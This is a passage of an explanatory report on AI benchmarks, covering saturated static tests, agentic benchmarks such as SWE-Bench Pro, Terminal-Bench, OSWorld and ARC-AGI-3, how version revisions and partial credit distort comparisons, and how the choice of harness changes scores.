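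The errors account for only part of the increase. Even if no model could solve the 19 faulty problems, 31 sound ones remained, and o4-mini solved only three problems in total. But the errors do affect how to interpret earlier plateaus. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs on the easier tiers and found that 32 runs of GPT-5 added just one problem that no other run had solved. Some of the problems that no run solved may have had wrong answers in the key, so the plateau may not have been entirely due to the models' limits.

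The next FrontierMath benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, doesn't use an answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, so no solution was available to leak when they chose the problems. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

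### What the old tests are still good for

A test that no longer separates the best models may still separate weaker ones, as long as it isn't too hard for them. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) compared four models with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They scored between 5% and 10% on HumanEval and between 26.6% and 28.1% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU was so hard for these models that their scores were little help in telling which was best. MMLU is more useful for comparing models in the middle of the range.

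Developers can also use an old test to predict how a large model will perform before they finish training it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 with HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. On average over a group of problems, the pass rate followed the formula

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are constants estimated from the smaller models. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest exercises and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. For this purpose, it helps that HumanEval has exercises easy enough for small models to solve at least occasionally.

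HumanEval is also convenient for comparing the same model under different conditions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval+ to study how instructions about format, persona and urgency affect a model's code. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) turns HumanEval exercises into longer conversations in which the model must keep revising its code.

A saturated test can still help detect faults in the software or settings used to run a model. If a model that normally scores 90% suddenly scores 75%, such a fault is the likely cause. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies and found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. With one host, OpenAI's gpt-oss model performed equally well at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting wasn't reaching the model.

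## The move to agentic benchmarks

Static benchmarks were nearing saturation as AI companies began to sell their models as agents. Brand and Denain point out that SWE-bench Verified tests the skills that programming tools such as Cursor and Claude Code need. Those tools open files, run code and correct their own mistakes, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, advertises engineering work that runs for days, in which the model directs hundreds of other agents.

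That page's score table covers 14 benchmarks, and only one, on reading charts, is labeled "no tools". Independent testers have also moved toward tests that let the model use tools. Artificial Analysis gives such tests 70% of the weight in version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks.

Long tasks also stay difficult after the individual steps have become easy. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Real agents recover from some errors, but length still matters. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) found that agents fully completed almost none of the longest tasks, even though they got much of the work right.

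### What the agent does and what counts as success

In the SWE-bench family, the agent changes the code of an existing software project, and tests check whether the change works. Nearly half of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from a single project, the web framework Django. SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is broader. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

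Both benchmarks take their tasks from changes that programmers had already made, so the solutions existed before the benchmarks did. For DeepSWE, the company Datacurve wrote 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects. It never submitted the solutions to those projects, which makes it less likely that a model has trained on them. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's hand-written tests check what the program does and don't require a particular implementation. DeepSWE's solutions have about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

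Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a wider range of jobs. The 80 tasks in the first release included configuring networks, analyzing data and dealing with security vulnerabilities. Each task came with a container, a solution that people had checked, and a set of tests. In version 3.0, the agent may have to produce a database, an engineering drawing, a musical score or a formal proof.

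OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer. The agent gets an instruction and a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux, and a script checks the machine's state at the end. One task is to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. The median task takes a person about two minutes.

The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are much longer, taking a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to find the correct amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and ask the user about an inconsistency. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the agent has to do. Software simulates the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts.

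In web research, the agent searches for information and returns an answer. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. The grader compares the answer with a reference, so grading is nearly as simple as on MMLU, even if the agent has visited dozens of pages.

Tau-bench simulates customer service. One language model plays a customer of a shop, an airline or a phone company, while the agent talks to the customer and uses the company's tools. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the scoring in one release of the second edition, τ²-bench. For retail and airline tasks, the company's final database must match the one that the correct actions would have produced, and the agent must have given the customer any required information. By default, that release used whichever model OpenAI offered as "gpt-4.1" to play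 the customer, so the simulated customer could change without any change to the benchmark.

Paid professional work often has no single correct result that software could check, so people grade it. For GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the score, called the automation rate, is the share of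 projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

### How quickly agentic benchmarks age

Many agentic benchmarks began with low scores, but few kept them for long.

| Benchmark | Earlier top score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% | 80.9% | 6 months, to February 2026 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 60.8% (July 2025) | 83.5% (June 2026) | 11 months |
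| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 13 months |

The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which also withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of the benchmark. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, the later score already exceeds the makers' 72% estimate for human performance.

Most of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came late. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported a top score of 16.1% in July. Claude Fable 5.1 later scored 17.9%, and its successor reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Those last two scores correspond to 43 and 99 successes on 240 projects, a difference far too large to be chance. A forecast based on the first nine months would have badly underestimated the November score.

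Artificial Analysis now lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 and two later editions of tau-bench as legacy evaluations, alongside MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. It replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Intelligence Index, but version 5.0 no longer includes DeepSWE.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers wrote version 3.0 because the leading models had similar scores on version 2.1. The maintainers report that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%. On version 3.0's 74 harder tasks, the two models scored 33.8% and 21.1%, so the gap grew from 4.9 to 12.7 percentage points.

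The wider gap is better evidence that Fable 5 is the stronger model, but less conclusive than it looks. With one attempt per task, the 12.7-point gap on version 3.0 would have a standard error of about 7 points and fall just short of statistical significance. The maintainers reduced the error by running several attempts per task, but repeated attempts can't show how the models would do on other tasks. Agentic benchmarks have few tasks because each one takes so much work to write and check. None in the table above has more than 731, about a twentieth of the number of questions in MMLU.

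### One name, several tests

Maintainers often revise agentic benchmarks, and version numbers can be misleading. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has the same 89 tasks as version 2.0, with 28 of them repaired. Version 3.0 was a new and much harder test, but version 4.0 is a revision of 3.0. In 4.0, the maintainers removed 8 tasks, fixed 19 and set a time limit of eight hours for every task. Two of the removed tasks had become so easy that all the latest models solved them in five attempts out of five. Removing such tasks lowers every model's score slightly, although the models haven't changed.

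The maintainers chose the number 4.0 under a new rule. The first number changes when evaluators must run the agents again, for example because the tasks or time limits have changed. The second changes when they only need to regrade old attempts, and the third changes when old results remain valid. Version 2.1, which came before this rule, changed both instructions and resource limits, so today it would need a new first number.

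In July 2025, OSWorld's makers fixed more than 300 reported problems and named the result OSWorld-Verified. They did not give it a new version number, and they put the new tasks in the same place online as the old ones. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that evaluators had been keeping their own copies of the benchmark, and that some had modified tasks to get higher scores. Some tasks had also changed because they relied on live websites. For example, one required a file that speedtest.net no longer offered.

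A new version of a benchmark can change the scoring rule as well as the tasks. In τ²-bench 0.2.0, the grader checked the database and the required information in retail tasks. In version 1.0.0, most retail tasks combine the database check with a list of statements for a language model to judge, but only 40 of the 114 tasks have any statements in that list. The same release changed the customer's instructions or the reference solution in some tasks. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* therefore compares only results from the same release.

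#### Partial credit

Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have about 27 checkpoints on average, such as whether the agent entered the right amount. The full score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score also gives credit for unfinished tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had a full score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. It scored 83.5% on the older OSWorld-Verified.

Epoch AI uses the full score in its chart. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 instead gives partial scores on an "offline set" of version 2.1, where Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 83.5%. Opus 4.8 also scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but on different tasks and under a different scoring rule. Comparing Fable 5.2's 89.3% with Opus 4.8's 20.6% would be just as misleading, because the version, tasks and scoring rule differ as well as the model.

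No simple formula converts a partial score into a full score. If an agent had an independent 97% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete 44% of tasks. At 54.8% per checkpoint, it would complete almost none. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. Two agents with the same partial score could therefore have very different full scores, depending on how their failures are spread across tasks.

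#### Splits and dropped tasks

Some benchmarks have both a public and a private set of tasks. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists separate leaderboards for the public and private sets of SWE-Bench Pro, so a score labeled only "SWE-Bench Pro" could come from either.

Scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark in Anthropic's table, are even harder to compare. The table gives 76.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, each lab's scores are based on different tasks. The 15-point gap could therefore reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as the ability of the models.

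Evaluators also leave out tasks that don't run properly on their machines. *OSWorld* allows evaluators to skip the 8 of the benchmark's 369 tasks that use Google Drive. OpenAI tested o3 and later GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and its later models on all 500. Epoch AI uses 484.

Dropping tasks can have little effect on a score. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 excluded tasks would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solved all the other tasks and none of the 16.

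### What a new version did to Terminal-Bench scores

Measuring the effect of a benchmark revision requires running the same models on both the old and new versions. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that maintainers do this for every revision, and that readers treat the two versions as separate tests if they haven't.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). Most scored higher on 2.1. The largest gain, reported by the Terminal-Bench team in May 2026, was 12.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, equivalent to solving about 11 more of the 89 tasks with the same model. A launch table that compared Opus 4.6's score on 2.0 with a newer model's score on 2.1 would have skewed the comparison by about 12 points in the newer model's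 favor.

Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents passed each of them at most 15% of the time on version 2.0 but more than half the time on version 2.1, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Other repairs made tasks stricter and lowered their pass rates.

The order of the agents changed much less than their scores. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. But the change in score varied by agent, so nobody can convert an old score to the new version by adding a fixed number of points. Opus 4.6 gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted and rose three places, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness gained less than predicted. The two weakest agents lost points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so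 making them solvable barely helped agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

A similar check shows how revisions can exaggerate progress on WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) report that the top score rose from 43% for GPT-4 in 2024 to 98% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. They had corrected the benchmark in between, so they also tested GPT-4 on both versions. It scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one.

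About 8 of the 55 points therefore come from the corrections. Another 6 come from GPT-4 scoring 49% in the rerun instead of its original 43%, perhaps because the researchers ran the model differently. That leaves about 41 points for better models. Styles and Miller treat even the corrected trend as an upper bound on real progress, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have been trained on them.

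## How the harness changes the score

Changing the harness can turn a poor score into a nearly perfect one, or make no measurable difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in another at the same reasoning effort. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's scores in three very different harnesses were usually within a few points of each other.

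### The parts of a harness

A harness starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads along with the task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. The system prompt and tool descriptions together take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Even one sentence can matter. The ARC-AGI-3 prompt includes the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Without it, a model might reply with only its next move and lose what it had worked out.

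The tool interface determines what the model can do. In one test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the harness let it run its own code. For a maze-like game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to model the patrols. Having fewer tools can also help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Removing tools may have little effect on strong coding models. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's result on 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task.

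The harness also manages the model's memory. When the record of a run becomes too long for the model to read, mini-SWE-agent has to stop because it can't shorten the record. In Liu and Han's study, 11 of 45 attempts with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B ended this way. Claude Code and OpenCode, which can shorten the record through a process called compaction, lost at most one. But they still failed most of the same tasks, so compaction would have made few of those 11 attempts succeed.

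Retries help when a single step goes wrong. For example, a reply may hit its length limit and break off. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. On a set of 447 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended on a broken-off reply, and 33 of those failed. Replies also broke off in 52 of Claude Code's attempts, but only one attempt ended that way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes software that similarly requests a new reply if the model's structured answer is invalid.

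Finally, stopping rules limit how long the model can keep trying. On ARC-AGI-3, the official harness stops a model that has used five times as many moves as the median human on a level. A model that would have solved the level on its next move gets no credit for it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, introduces 135 small games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and the player presses a key or selects a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Twenty-five of the games are public, 55 are "semi-private" ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people had completed on their first encounter.

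The score compares the model's moves with those of a human:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of moves among testers who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many moves scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count more than earlier ones, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure.

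A model can therefore score 60% by completing every level with about 29% more moves than the human figure, or by playing some levels efficiently and failing the rest, so the score isn't the share of games it solved. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

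### How GPT-5.6 Sol lost track of the game

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. OpenAI found this puzzling because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

Sol writes private reasoning before each visible reply. ARC Prize's harness kept the replies but discarded the reasoning after every move. Suppose the model concludes on move 12 that a key rotates a container and that the rotation decides which side gets painted. If its reply contains only the move and a brief note, then on move 13 it can see which key it pressed but not what it concluded. It has to work out the rule again and may get a different answer. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation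 exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model eventually lost its early moves too.

OpenAI ran Sol with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One retained the private reasoning between moves, and the other used compaction instead of dropping old messages. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The result doesn't show how much each setting contributed.

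This result casts doubt on some earlier explanations of low scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied recordings of GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and concluded that the model had trouble combining its observations into a single theory. In one game, GPT-5.5 noted that objects moved as mirror images, then moved from one comparison to another, including Tetris and Pong. A model that can't see its earlier reasoning might well behave this way, so the harness may have caused at least part of the problem.

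OpenAI's experiment doesn't show that Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported the results as a contest between the two. OpenAI tested Sol on the public games with its own settings, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, in the official harness and only at "high" effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was about 40% lower than its public one. With the same drop under OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games. That is a rough guess, since ARC Prize has described the public games as easier in its paper and as harder in its current testing policy.

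### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. Its standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it writes in its replies. The other, the Provider Adapter, is a provider harness that retains private reasoning and uses compaction. The scores and costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last column is the difference between the two scores.

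| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider harness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |

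The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in their columns, but they come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the harness raised the score by between 36 and 81 points.

Raising effort from low to maximum increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the provider harness. This is probably because the standard harness makes the model reconstruct its understanding of the game on every move. Reasoning longer each time lets the model recover more of that understanding and may also help it write better notes. When earlier reasoning is retained, a little thought per move is enough because the conclusions accumulate.

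The "none" row fits this explanation. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. Without private reasoning, it has to do any thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking probably moves into the private reasoning and is lost. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and it ran each setting only once, so this is a guess.

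The scores in the provider harness column are also flat partly because of a ceiling effect. Astra scored 96.7% without any reasoning, so it had little left to gain. On harder games, reasoning effort might matter in that harness too. The small differences within the column could easily be chance.

The provider harness helped Astra finish more games and play them more efficiently. If ARC Prize ran every public and semi-private game at all six effort levels, there were 480 combinations of game and effort level. Astra solved 167 of these in both harnesses. Since it solved nearly all of them in the provider harness, it probably solved only about a third in the standard one. On the 167 it solved in both, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster in the provider harness.

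#### Did the standard harness change?

Comparing Astra with Sol is fair only if the standard harness stayed the same from July to September. Neither ARC Prize's post on Astra nor its testing policy mentions a change, and the available descriptions agree. According to the original system prompt, the model's whole reply would be carried forward. In July, OpenAI reported that the harness kept past moves and brief notes but not private reasoning. In September, ARC Prize wrote that the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. But the September post doesn't mention the 175,000-character limit, so ARC Prize may have changed it.

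ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending on a semi-private run at $10,000, but ARC Prize made an exception for Astra. Every Astra run in the table cost more than the cap. If the cap applied to Sol, Astra also had the advantage of a larger budget.

Even so, Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% are the closest available comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the coverage, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. Using the standard harness for both models reduces the gap from about 92 points to about 55, which is still a very large improvement for one new model.

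Other models' low scores were partly due to the harness too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level in the company's harness, while its official score was 30.16%. But a more elaborate harness doesn't guarantee a high score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a version of the OpenClaw harness with memory and code execution scored only 5.2% on the public games.

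By November 2026 the benchmark was saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list has no column for the harness, so it doesn't show whether the three models ran under the same conditions.

### Harness effects in coding

Public leaderboards also show large harness effects on coding benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in Scale AI's standard harness, SEAL, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues note that six leading models spanned only 4.9 points in SEAL, about half the gap between Opus 4.5's two scores. With 731 tasks, that 9.5-point gap is too large to be chance. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, so the two runs may also have differed in effort or budget.

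The range on Terminal-Bench is even wider. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine harnesses, from 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. Faulty tasks may explain part of this gap, since the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised the score of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code more than that of any other model and harness combination in the maintainers' comparison.

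A developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's neutral harness, and 65.8% in Google's own Gemini CLI. For the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two harnesses were practically tied.

#### Fifty tasks and a 40-fold difference in tokens

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) is a controlled study that changes only the harness, keeping the model and tasks the same. Vats and Golev ran two models (Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5) in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK). Each combination attempted the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro once, with largely identical system prompts and a 15-minute limit per task.

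For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between any two harnesses. On 50 tasks, 8 points is only four tasks, and all the smaller gaps were well within chance. The types of failure differed more clearly. Vats and Golev classified 14 failures in OpenHands-SDK as plausible but wrong solutions, and found none in the other two harnesses.

OpenCode's reported token use per solved task was about 40 times Goose's, but the real gap is probably smaller. With Qwen, Goose's reported total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, and OpenCode's to about 26,000. Goose may have used fewer tokens, but its count seems to leave out much of the input, because 750 is very little for a harness that has to send the model its instructions and the record of the run each turn. Vats and Golev relied on each harness's own token count and mention differences in counting as one possible cause of the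 gap.

#### A rerun as the yardstick

Because scores also vary between identical runs, Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness with that of repeating an identical run. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on most of the remaining tasks. The table shows the percentage solved in the larger set, with both results for any combination of model and harness they ran twice.

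| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

No harness was best for every model. The average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across the four models differed by only 0.2 points, even though Claude Code's prompt is about 20 times as long. A typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hard tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

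The DeepSeek column shows why reruns are necessary. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant, and without the first run it would have looked like a harness effect. When the two runs were combined, the difference was no longer significant.

Both of the larger exceptions involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses, probably in part because of the broken-off replies. With a higher limit on reply length, it succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts on the affected tasks, up from 86, though the increase could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A harness that suits one model or set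 of tasks may not suit another.

Costs varied by less than 10% between harnesses for some models, but by a factor of three to four for GLM-5.3-Flash. For that model, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success from using Claude Code. The harness with the shortest prompt, mini-SWE-agent, wasn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it used the most tokens because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and re-sent a growing record at each step.

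#### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice between comparable leading models. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. They also cite Epoch AI, which found differences of up to 15 points on the full benchmark.

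Liu and Han, however, found that changing the model affected scores more than changing the harness did. The same was true on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark they cite, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. But neither result refutes the argument, which concerns models of similar ability. Liu and Han's models solved between about 10 and 38 of the 45 tasks, so changing the model was bound to have a large effect.

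The range of scores depends just as much on which harnesses are compared. Liu and Han compared three products that people use for coding. Including a harness that is poorly suited to the task, or one that its makers have tuned to the benchmark, will produce a wider range. The harness can therefore affect scores more than the model does on some leaderboards but not on others.

### When a harness changes what gets solved

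A harness that takes away something the model can't replace changes which tasks the model solves. In a coding task, much of the important information is in the repository, so an agent that has lost its notes can reopen a file or rerun the tests. This uses more tokens but may not affect the result. In ARC-AGI-3, the screen shows where the objects are but not the rules the model has inferred. If the model loses those inferences, it has to experiment again, and the extra moves lower its score. This probably explains why the same kind of memory loss hurts performance much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on SWE-bench.

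A slower harness can also cause failures when tasks have a time limit. Buchanan and colleagues found that switching from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points with the same OpenAI model. Raising the time limit for each task closed the gap, and they concluded that the agents in Terminus 2 had been running out of time, not that they couldn't solve the tasks. With enough time, the choice of harness mainly affected how long the work took.

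More time wouldn't have closed the gap on ARC-AGI-3 in the same way, because Astra solved fewer games in the standard harness even though its runs there already cost more than those in the provider harness. Evaluators can tell whether a harness is slow or limits the model in some other way by rerunning the model in the lower-scoring harness with a larger budget. If the gap closes, the harness was slow, but if it remains, the harness probably doesn't give the model information or tools it needs.

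### One standard harness or each provider's own?

The ARC-AGI-3 results led to a dispute about what a fair test should hold constant. ARC Prize at first refused to use special harnesses for official scores, while OpenAI argued that evaluators should test its models with the settings it uses in its own products.

#### ARC Prize's case

ARC Prize wants to measure how well an AI system handles a new problem without preparation. It thinks a future system with general intelligence shouldn't need outside help designed for the task. This is a good reason to exclude a harness that contains hints about the games, but a weaker reason to discard the model's reasoning, since keeping that isn't specific to any task. ARC Prize's policy is also meant to give people and models the same conditions, and human testers could remember why they made their last move. They didn't have a code interpreter, so the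 same principle would still exclude the harness in which Astra wrote its own programs.

ARC Prize's next premise is that a harness can contain its designer's intelligence. To show this, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. But neither of these games was among the three the researchers had used, so the harness did carry over to one unseen game, though not to the other. The result is also little evidence about general settings such as compaction, which gave Astra 99.9% on games that weren't public.

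Using the same interface for every model removes one difference between tests, but it doesn't necessarily make the scores comparable, because the interface can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it tests them under unfamiliar conditions. According to The Decoder, the dispute was also about whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude.

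ARC Prize also can't fully control what happens on the provider's side, and it acknowledges that a model may use tools behind the provider's interface, where outsiders can't see them. It expects the best general ideas from harnesses to move behind that interface over time, as it says happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum commenter momom2 compares refusing all harnesses to refusing to let models reason step by step. If providers keep building such techniques into their systems, a "standard harness" will keep less and less of the test setup the same across models.

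#### OpenAI's case

OpenAI assumes that a benchmark measures a model together with its settings and harness, and ARC Prize's own table for Astra supports this. Deciding which combination to test is harder.

OpenAI argues that a model should be tested in the harness people actually use. It trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction and uses both features in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without them may underestimate what customers get. This argument is convincing for someone who wants to know what OpenAI's products can do, but less so for a developer who plans to use the model in a different harness, because the score includes the quality of OpenAI's memory management. Any developer who uses OpenAI's interface can at least use the same settings, so the score doesn't depend on private software.

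OpenAI also recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with its preferred settings, which is the weakest part of its case. If every provider chooses its own settings, a gap between two models' scores may come from the models, the settings or the effort each company put into finding those settings. In its July experiment, OpenAI improved its own model's score but left Opus 5 with the official harness. The Strands result suggests that Opus 5 could have gained a great deal from a different harness too.

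#### Where the dispute ended up

In response to OpenAI, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejected harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. Since September, ARC Prize has said that it will publish clearly labeled results from both of its harnesses.

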